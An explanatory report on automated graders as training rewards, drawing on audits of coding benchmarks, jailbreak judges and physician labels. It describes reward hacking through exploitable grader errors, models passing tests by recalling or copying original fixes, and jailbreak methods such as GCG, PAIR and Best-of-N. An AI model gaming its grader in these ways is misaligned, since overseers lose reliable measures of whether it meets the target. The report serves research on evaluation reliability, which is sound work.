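# How reliable automated graders are as training signals when the truth is noisy or slow to arrive

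## Automated graders and the five properties of a verifiable task

An automated grader is a program or a model that scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. A benchmark runs the grader once to measure the system and reports the result. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from rewards, uses the grader's score as the reward, so each round of training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, because a final answer or a running program is quick to check and people rarely dispute the verdict. Developers would like to train in the same way for safety, forecasting and research, where people may dispute the verdict or wait a year for it.

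The policy is the model being trained. The target is what the designer wants the score to measure, such as whether an answer is correct or a reply is harmless. A trusted label is the best available judgement of whether an output meets the target, usually from careful people or from the eventual outcome. A grader is useful to the extent that its scores agree with the trusted labels, and in training the scores must keep agreeing with them as the policy changes.

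### How a score trains a model

The usual recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, trace the name to Tülu 3, an open training recipe for language models, and the recipe's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses to it. The grader gives each response a reward *r*, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each response by comparing it with its group:

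*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy writes eight programs and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of roughly 1.7 and each failing one has an advantage of roughly −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

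The formula does not refer to the target, so if one of the two passing programs is wrong but happens to satisfy the tests, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi say that the procedure amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

Graders differ mainly in what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and usually compares it with a stored key. Some checkers compare the text literally, so they reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2"; others apply numeric tolerances or algebra. A few need no key. For example, the Sudoku checker in *RLVE* (2025), which describes a set of training environments for language models, tests the finished grid against the puzzle's rules, because one puzzle can have many valid solutions. A test suite runs the policy's program and checks what it does.

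A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless. The reward models that developers fit to human preferences are similar, and the essay *Rethinking Verifiability* treats them as approximations to a human checker that developers adopt because human checking is expensive. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output, often by applying a rubric, a written list of criteria, one item at a time. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports grading web pages with checklists that averaged 25.9 items, under headings such as functional correctness, visual quality and layout.

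### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader makes a false acceptance when it rewards an output that does not meet the target, and a false rejection when it withholds reward from an output that does. Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. The Qwen Team found test suites that would falsely reject a program with the correct spelling because they hard-coded a typographical error as the expected output. A false acceptance occurs when a program passes the tests by fetching the official fix from the internet and pasting it in, without any problem-solving.

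Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones. They find enough exceptions, though, that they attribute the direction of error to what the grader checks and who built it, not simply to the kind of grader. One example comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the official graders and those generated by *Veritas*, a system that writes graders automatically, are both programs that check the same tasks. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the generated graders err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accept wrong ones.

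Safety work can reverse the meaning of these terms. A safety classifier looks for harm, so its builders call harm the "positive" class, and a harmful reply that it misses is a false negative. In training, the same error rewards the policy for a harmful reply, so it is a false acceptance, which would be a false positive in the terminology of Gupta and Joshi's survey. A classifier with a published false positive rate of 2% wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. In training, that is the false rejection rate, and it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier misses. The mapping reverses again if the policy is an attacker rewarded for eliciting harmful replies, because a false alarm then earns an undeserved reward. In this report, a missed harm is a false acceptance and a false alarm is a false rejection, unless the policy is such an attacker.

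### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei published *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the best-known account of which tasks suit this kind of training. It starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but is quick to check. For other tasks the effort is similar, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Still other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

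Under the law itself, a task becomes easier to train AI for in direct proportion to its verifiability. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the check correlates with the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
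5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem.

Wei argues that when a task has these properties, training can take many steps in a short time and each step provides a lot of signal. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, for problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. He expects that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

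He also points out that people can create this asymmetry. Answers to competition mathematics problems are hard to check unaided but trivial to check with an answer key. Code is tedious to check by reading, but a programmer who first writes tests with ample coverage can then check any submission quickly. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material privileged information, meaning information that the developer has during training but that neither the developer nor the policy can derive from the problem and the solution alone. Verifiability therefore depends on both the task and the material prepared for checking it. Preparing that material takes labour, and any mistake in it carries over into every later grade.

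### Where the account is weak

Wei calls the first property objective truth but defines it as agreement, and people can agree on something false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who agreed, wrongly, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. It then adds a category that Wei's list does not cover, fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such a task, a grader that matches human judgement perfectly can still reward wrong answers.

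A grader and a reference solution can also agree on a wrong answer in software tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, examined tasks that no agent solved in four attempts. The leading cause of false zeros was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the grader. Both derived the answer in the same wrong way, so the reference passed and every correct answer failed. The developers now trust a zero only after an independent check has substituted the expected answer into the original problem.

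*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where raters irreducibly disagree, no grader that always gives the same verdict on the same output can be perfectly accurate. For example, if 30% of careful raters call a reply harmful and 70% do not, the grader's best verdict is "not harmful", which still contradicts a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time. The result depends on treating each rater's label as correct. A designer can avoid the limit by choosing to count the majority view as correct instead, though this does not show that the majority is right.

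The problem with "low noise" matters more for training. Wei defines it as correlation with quality, which doesn't separate random errors from errors tied to some feature of the output. Two graders might each wrongly accept 25 of the 500 bad responses in a set of 1,000. One errs at random, while the other accepts any response that opens with a certain stock phrase, as 25 of the bad ones happen to do. If the graders match on the good responses, they correlate equally well with quality, so they are equal on Wei's fourth property. No habit the policy learns can raise a bad response's chance of acceptance above 5% under the random grader, whereas under the other, a policy that happens to produce the phrase and then repeats it can push that chance towards 100%. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Reward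 hacking, which means raising the score without meeting the target, depends on exploitable errors.

A high correlation with human rankings of models can also hide poor accuracy on individual comparisons. The Qwen Team compared its rubric judges with human annotators on 671 web-development tasks across eight models. The judges' rankings of the models had correlations of 0.81 and 0.905 with the human ranking. On 15,698 individual head-to-head comparisons, the judges agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time, and the judge that ranked the models better did worse. The treatment of ties may account for part of that gap. Still, the recipe above learns from differences between individual responses, so agreement with people on model rankings is weak evidence that a judge will make a good reward.

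Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property, since a solution either passes or fails, but replies that averaging over many examples gives a continuous number. That average ranks models, but it doesn't rank the solutions to one problem, which his definition requires. A group of eight failed solutions still gives the policy no training signal.

### Is the law measured?

Wei claims that two quantities are proportional but gives no scale for either. His evidence is that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years was easy to verify, and that AI systems have solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it means that popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

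Some researchers have measured the asymmetry between solving and checking on which the law rests. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step, with human annotators as the standard. All three judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares accuracy at solving and checking across task types. It finds that Sudoku and 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, are among the tasks that are easier to check relative to their difficulty, while matrix multiplication is not. These results make the asymmetry credible for mathematics and puzzles. However, the law is about how readily a policy learns from the check, and the evidence for that is informal.

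Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from April 2026, is the most striking example. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to verify and need little new thinking. That forecast, if correct, fits the law. But a reader commented under the post that such tasks are also easy to split up among a large team of workers who know little of the context, and that good performance on the longest of them may owe more to this than to training against a grader. A list of successes isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

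The Qwen Team goes further and holds that the old asymmetry has reversed for coding agents, so that plausible solutions are now easy to produce and reliable checks are scarce. An O'Reilly commentary also warns that verification may prove the harder part, in discussing a similar thesis by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tasks can be automated to the extent that they are verifiable. This need not contradict *Hard2Verify*, because checking a step of a proof is different from checking that a large program does what its user wants, which the user may not have worked out. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats verifiability as a number between 0 and 1 in a model of human effort, makes the related point that even with perfect checking, people still have to specify what they want.

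### Scalable, faithful, robust

*The Verification Horizon* has a shorter list than Wei's: a training signal should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable signal is easy to produce in the quantities that training needs. A faithful signal reflects the user's real intent rather than a narrow surrogate. A robust signal gives verdicts that hold up across varied and adversarial inputs, including those from a policy that grows stronger by optimising against them.

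By the team's estimate, most graders have two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. These ratings are rough, and the team's own experience casts doubt on the one for model judges. Judges that saw only source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer and longer code, so it is hard to call them faithful once training had begun. Scalability is also relative. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) groups large model judges with human annotators as slow and expensive because it compares them with running a test.

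The scheme repairs two of the faults in Wei's list. Faithfulness refers to what the user wanted, so universal agreement doesn't guarantee it. Robustness separates the random grader from the one with the stock phrase, which "low noise" could not do. But the scheme no longer treats time separately, so it has no entry for a verdict that is cheap and faithful but a year late. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes time in its definition. It counts a task as verifiable by humans only if an expert can establish the truth of an output within an acceptable delay and at a cost below what someone will pay. By that definition, the same task can be verifiable for a buyer who can wait but not for a developer with a training run to finish.

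### Four tasks rated

The table applies Wei's properties to four tasks without a model judge. A jailbreak reply is a model's response to a prompt designed to get past its refusals, and the task is to judge whether the reply gives harmful help.

| Property | Function with unit tests | Jailbreak reply | One-year forecast | Research idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth (agreement) | High, for behaviour the tests cover | Mixed: clear cases at both ends, dispute between | High once the date arrives | Low, sometimes for years |
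| Fast | Seconds | Minutes or more for a careful reader | A year | Months to years |
| Scalable | Yes | Limited by expert time | Many at once, all after the wait | No: each needs its own study |
| Low noise | Good, but gaps in the tests are systematic | Depends on the rater and the written policy | Poor for any single question | Poor: a good idea can fail through bad execution |
| Continuous reward | Partial: share of tests passed | Possible with a graded harm scale | Yes, with a scoring rule | Only through ratings |

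Even tests that give clear results can measure something narrower than whether code is good. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on tracking progress at hard-to-verify tasks, cites a finding by the AI evaluation organisation METR that maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass a well-known test-based benchmark.

The forecast shows that a task can have an objective answer and still get a noisy grade. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so the better forecaster gets the worse score three times in ten. Over many questions this averages out, since the error is random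 and gives the policy nothing to exploit, but adding questions doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

A model judge improves the second and third rows for the tasks in the right-hand columns, because it can grade a jailbreak reply, a forecast or a research proposal in seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. However, it does this by scoring a substitute for the true result. The outcome of a forecast is not yet known, so the judge's grade measures whether the reasoning looks sound now. Its grade for a research idea measures whether the proposal resembles ones that people, or models, have rated as promising. The substitute is closer to the target for a jailbreak reply, because the judge can read the whole reply, but it must still predict what a careful expert would say about, for instance, whether a set of chemical instructions would work. Medicine uses the term "surrogate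 outcomes" for early measurements that replace later ones, and the judge's grades are a similar substitute.

The noise row may also appear to improve. A judge that gives the same score each time is easily mistaken for an accurate one when nobody has a trusted label to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues describe this lack of trusted labels in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend. The true signal is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action, which researchers cannot safely wait to observe. They therefore use substitutes such as honesty tests. Training for human approval of the results then increases the share of remaining errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

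The size of the substitution can be measured wherever some trusted labels exist. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, proposes dividing the gain on an independent panel by the gain on the training grader, and reporting both gains. A ratio near 1 means that the improvement was real, and a ratio near 0 means that the policy improved only at satisfying its grader. The survey also recommends reporting the grader's error rate on outputs from the start and end of training, labelled the same way, and searching deliberately for inputs that the grader wrongly accepts. It reports that robotics researchers have not yet run such a search against a learned grader.

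## Audits of graders against human labels

In an audit, a grader scores a fixed set of outputs, careful people label the same outputs, and the auditor counts how often the two differ and in which direction. An audit costs far less than a training experiment because it doesn't involve training a model, but it measures the grader only on the outputs that someone chose to collect.

Auditors usually report precision, the share of accepted outputs that meet the target, and recall, the share of outputs meeting the target that the grader accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate). Precision depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the grader. For example, if a checker marks 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right, and accepts 360 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, its recall is 0.90 and its precision is 360/364, or 0.99. If only 40 of the 1,000 answers were right, the same checker with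 the same error rates would accept about 36 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to about 0.85.

### Answer checkers and test suites

Graders do best on mathematics. In the audits that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based mathematics checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Nearly every answer they rewarded was correct, but on average 7 to 14% of correct answers got no reward. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

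Another audit in the survey examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. A share this high is compatible with a recall of around 0.9. If 85% of a policy's answers are right and the checker's recall is 0.89, then about 38% of the answers it rejects will be right.

A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. One auditor rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of common checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The audit also found that one checker consistently accepted answers that were off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. This error is probably harmless in training, because a policy would have to come within one of the right answer to benefit from it.

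For code, the most detailed recent audit is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has 500 problems, each based on a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The model reads the issue and changes the code without seeing the tests. It passes if its code satisfies the tests that came with the maintainers' own fix, plus others that check whether it has broken anything else. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, so these tests had already received more scrutiny than most.

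In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that a reviewer flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. The maintainers' fix to one mathematics library, for example, dealt with three issues, but the problem describes only one. Models that fixed that one often failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

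The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are bad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that roughly 5 to 10% of the whole set is invalid, and attributed part of that range to how strictly a reviewer judges. Experts thus differ by a factor of two or three on how many of these tests are bad, even though running a test gives a grade in seconds.

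Checking repeated failures is also a good way to find false rejections, but not false acceptances, which are among the passes. Epoch AI points out that code can pass the tests while introducing bugs that they do not cover. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker, deliberately searching for false acceptances, found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. OpenAI came across another kind of undeserved pass when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the project's release notes. Tests that are too narrow favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out its own.

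OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the company withdrew its endorsement because tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Both benchmarks are fast and cheap to run, but OpenAI needed several large rounds of human labelling to find out whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified were right.

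### Jailbreak judges on disputed replies

Safety evaluation has no stored answer to compare a reply with. A typical test sends a model disguised harmful requests and reports the attack success rate, the share of prompts on which a grader decides that the model gave harmful help. Two graders from 2024 recur in later work. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, came with a classifier built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. StrongREJECT scores a reply between 0 and 1. Its designers were concerned about "empty" jailbreaks, replies that don't refuse but provide nothing harmful, which coarser graders had counted as successes. Developers usually validated such graders against human ratings on a held-out set of replies, and agreement was generally very high.

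*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that agreement holds under real attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The simplest attack sends the unchanged request several times. GCG searches for a suffix to the request that makes an affirmative reply more likely, and GCG-REINFORCE guides that search with a judge's score. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the prompt, samples up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful.

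Nearly all of the resulting replies were harmless, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The team therefore ran a StrongREJECT judge over everything and had people label only replies it scored above 0.5. The labellers rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness, not its competence, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. In a review of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, the researchers and hired labellers agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

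By these labels, 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) were harmful. The counts show that the paper's text swaps the two percentages, giving 78% for harmful replies and 22% for harmless ones. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged every reply in the pool, so nearly four in five of those flags were false positives. The judge's 22% precision is specific to the mix of attacks and models that the team chose.

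The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For this comparison, they cut the pool to 2,746 replies so that half were harmful for every pairing of model and attack, and random guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is near 0.1 with either figure.

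The judges' errors depended on the combination of model and attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. The paper's evidence is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

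Averaging the judges' scores didn't help either, as the averages showed no clear correlation with the human ratings. Votes improve accuracy when judges make different mistakes, and these judges tended to make the same ones. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all misjudged. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the second figure would have stayed near 54%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

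To check whether agreement among judges at least signals a correct verdict, the paper defines a concordance score:

*S* = 1 − *H*(*p*), with *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. With four judges, *S* is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the average *S* was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong. A developer who had no trusted labels and relied on unanimity would have had no warning of these errors.

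These results come from replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which are a small and difficult part of what an attack produces. If 9,000 of 10,000 replies were plain refusals that any judge recognises and the other 1,000 were flagged, a judge that got 57% of the flagged ones right would be correct on 9,570 replies, or 96%. The near-chance accuracy found here and the high agreement in earlier validation studies can therefore both be true. The audit also excludes harmful replies that StrongREJECT did not flag, so it cannot be used to estimate any judge's overall recall.

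For training, though, the disputed replies matter more than their number suggests. Obvious refusals all get the same grade, so the grade differences that the policy learns from depend on the disputed replies. When the judge grades those replies almost at random, the differences are mostly noise.

As a partial remedy, the researchers propose ReliableBench, a subset of the 41 requests out of 100 that the judges graded most accurately. Average accuracy on this subset is 70%, but the researchers ranked the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement comes from the selection. A benchmark limited to easily judged harms also leaves out those that graders misjudge, a bias that the researchers suspect in current safety evaluations.

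### Correcting the attack success rate

False alarms inflate attack success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for them by multiplying:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If a judge reports an attack success rate of 80% but only one in four of the replies it flags is harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. Of the attacks in the paper's main comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate.

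Best-of-N benefits from a judge's false alarms, even though it wasn't designed to fool the judge, because it makes many attempts and selects whatever the judge flags. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, which would be excellent in most uses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 replies and more than 99.99% for 10,000. An attack that never gets past the model's defences could then appear almost completely successful.

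Attacks that search step by step did little better. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as optimisation went on, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The paper suggests that such attacks mainly break down a model's refusal, without making its subsequent output more harmful.

The correction deals with only one kind of error. Among individual replies, those that are both flagged and harmful can be counted in two ways, as flagged replies times precision or as harmful replies times recall. Setting these equal gives

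true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

If the judge's reported rate is 50%, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75, the true rate is 40%, but the correction gives 30%. The audit cannot measure recall, so its corrected figures leave out any harm that the judge missed.

The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring a model broken. At a precision of 0.22, the chance that at least one flagged reply is really harmful would be 71% for five replies and 92% for ten, if the judge's errors are independent. They may well not be, because the judges were consistently wrong about certain requests, so ten flagged replies to one request could all result from the same mistake.

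### High agreement with a missing class

A grader can also fail by missing harm, even when its agreement score looks respectable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) kept the prompts, replies and rubric fixed and changed only the grader. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine published styles of attack, such as fictional framing or rewriting the request in the past tense. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 900 prompts for the first set of replies, and Gemma-3-12B did the same for the second. Eight general-purpose models then labelled each reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The reference label for each reply was the majority of three votes from one of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the reference labels also came from a model, agreement with them does not measure accuracy.

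Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the replies in the second set but never used the label "comply". The table shows the labels it assigned.

| Reference label | Replies | Llama-3.1-8B: refuse | Llama-3.1-8B: evasive | Llama-3.1-8B: comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 128 | 32 | 96 | 0 |
| Any other label | 772 | 688 | 84 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 720 | 180 | 0 |

Refusals account for the high agreement. In the reference labels, 644 of the 900 replies are refusals, so a program that always printed "refuse" would agree with them 71.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did about six points better. If the only question is whether the model complied, agreement rises to 772 out of 900, or 86%, the same as for a program that always printed "did not comply". The attack success rate from this grader is 0%, so an evaluator who trusted it would certify the model as safe.

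Cohen's kappa, a common alternative to raw agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given the two graders' label frequencies. Here the expected agreement is about 60%, so kappa is (78 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 0.45, which is low enough to raise some suspicion. But on another set of replies, from Phi-4-mini, the same grader had 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 while recognising only 2 of the 41 replies labelled compliant in the reference. A fixed rule had given 123 of the Phi-4-mini replies the same label for every grader, which raised both agreement and kappa.

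Bin Safi found the same collapse in two other small graders, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. This collapse makes reported attack success depend mostly on which grader is used. On the first set of replies, the share labelled "comply" ranged from 1.0% under Llama-3.1-8B to 24.8% under gpt-oss-20b, a 25-fold difference for the same text. On the second set, the highest rate was 22 times the lowest nonzero rate, which came from Gemma-2-9B. The share of replies that graders did not count as refusals varied much less, from 38 to 61% on the first set and from 20 to 38% on the second. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate was two to three times the lowest on both sets.

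The likely cause is the rubric's wording combined with the disguises. The rubric describes evasion as a reply that deflects into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without usable detail, and several of the attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. Of the 63 past-tense replies in the second set that the reference called compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliant. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, because gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The graders that avoided the collapse were either larger or reasoned before answering, while the small ones produced a single word. Bin Safi did not test whether letting the small models reason would prevent the failure. She also left out classifiers fine-tuned for safety, so her result doesn't apply to the HarmBench classifier or to StrongREJECT.

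Human raters who read a sample of the replies found more compliance than the reference did. Weighted to represent the full sets, their labels give compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference on the same sample. The samples are small (99 and 89 rated replies), and the interval for the second estimate runs from 19% to 41%. They are large enough to show that Llama-3.1-8B's figure of 0% on both was wrong, but too small to rank the better graders.

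As a remedy, Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each grader used each label, which requires no human labels and makes it easy to see when a grader never used "comply". She also proposes automatically flagging any grader that uses a label no more than a third as often as other competent graders do, but only when another grader uses that label on at least 10% of replies. On the Phi-4-mini replies, no grader used "comply" that often, so the rule flagged none of the three graders that had each missed at least three-quarters of the compliant replies. Well-defended models rarely comply, so the rule may not apply to them, even though evaluators would most want the check to work there.

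A grader like this one would be useless for training. If the policy earned 1 for any reply not labelled "comply", every reply would earn 1, and the developer would see a perfect safety score even though the policy had learned nothing about harm.

Differences in the graders and in which replies were checked may partly explain why the two audits found opposite errors. One team labelled only flagged replies, which include any false alarms, while the other study tracked every reply that the reference classed as compliant, which include any missed harms. In her review of earlier work, Bin Safi lists a test on 596 human-labelled outputs in which general-purpose judges had high precision but erratic recall, a pattern closer to her own results.

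### Safety graders on the five properties

Of Wei's five properties, safety judges clearly have speed, but their scalability is limited. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful material to commercial models for judging often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Evaluators who avoid this by running a small model on their own hardware may end up with one of the graders that Bin Safi saw collapse.

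People only partly agree on what counts as harmful. Two people labelling the same replies for Bin Safi chose the same one of six labels 85% of the time on the first set and 79% on the second. Results also depend on the written labelling policy. Some replies answered a harmless opposite of the request, for instance by explaining how to protect card data when the prompt asked how to steal it. Deciding whether these were refusals or evasions, together with two other rulings made after labelling, moved one grader's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%. The two audits also define harm differently, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful and Bin Safi's rubric requires specific, actionable information.

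A casual check would mislead most about noise. The reference judge's three votes disagreed on 12.1% of the replies in Bin Safi's first set, yet the compliance rate from any single round of votes stayed between 16.6% and 17.0% because the random errors cancelled out. Errors tied to fictional framing or the past tense did not cancel, and repeating the vote three times left the small graders' counts almost unchanged. Judges can also react to a reply's tone and style, not just its content. A policy controls its own style, so it may be able to exploit some of these errors.

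Some judges nominally provide the fifth property, a continuous reward. StrongREJECT, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1, which a training procedure could use to rank eight replies to one prompt. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and the five-point human ratings for Llama-3.1-8B, so a higher score on the disputed replies was little evidence of greater harm.

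## Studies of tasks on which human raters disagree

The audits of safety graders used human labels as the standard, but people also disagreed about those labels. An auditor needs to know why raters disagree with each other before blaming a grader for disagreeing with one of them.

### Slips, unclear questions and different values

Raters sometimes misread a reply or click the wrong button. Collecting more labels for each reply averages out these errors. If five raters would all call a reply safe on a careful reading, and each independently makes such a mistake one time in ten, the majority label is wrong less than 1% of the time.

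Raters sometimes disagree because the question or the rubric is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two cases. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Collecting more labels for an unclear question only shows how raters tend to guess. Supplying the context or defining the concept may lead raters to agree.

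Raters can also disagree because they hold different values, even when they understand the question in the same way. Two people may agree on what a chatbot said about a politician but disagree about whether it should have said it. Collecting another thousand labels would give a more precise estimate of how many people take each side, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

Suppose that 60% of a population would call a reply unsafe. A majority vote of five randomly chosen raters would match that view only 68% of the time. With 101 raters, the vote would match it about 98% of the time, but about 40 of the raters would still disagree with the label.

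### Cohen's kappa when raters are split

The same split limits how closely any grader can agree with individual raters, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proved. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, doesn't remove this limit. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on every reply in a benchmark, with the majority choosing "unsafe" for half of the replies and "safe" for the other half. A grader that always matches the majority agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so its kappa is (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.2, which most auditors would consider poor. Two randomly chosen raters agree only 52% of the time, for a kappa of 0.04. Against the majority labels, the same grader has a kappa of 1. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how well the raters agreed with each other and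 whether the grader was compared with individual or combined labels.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

To check the automated grader in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria from a set of 34. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one reply and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two physicians assigning labels at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.37.

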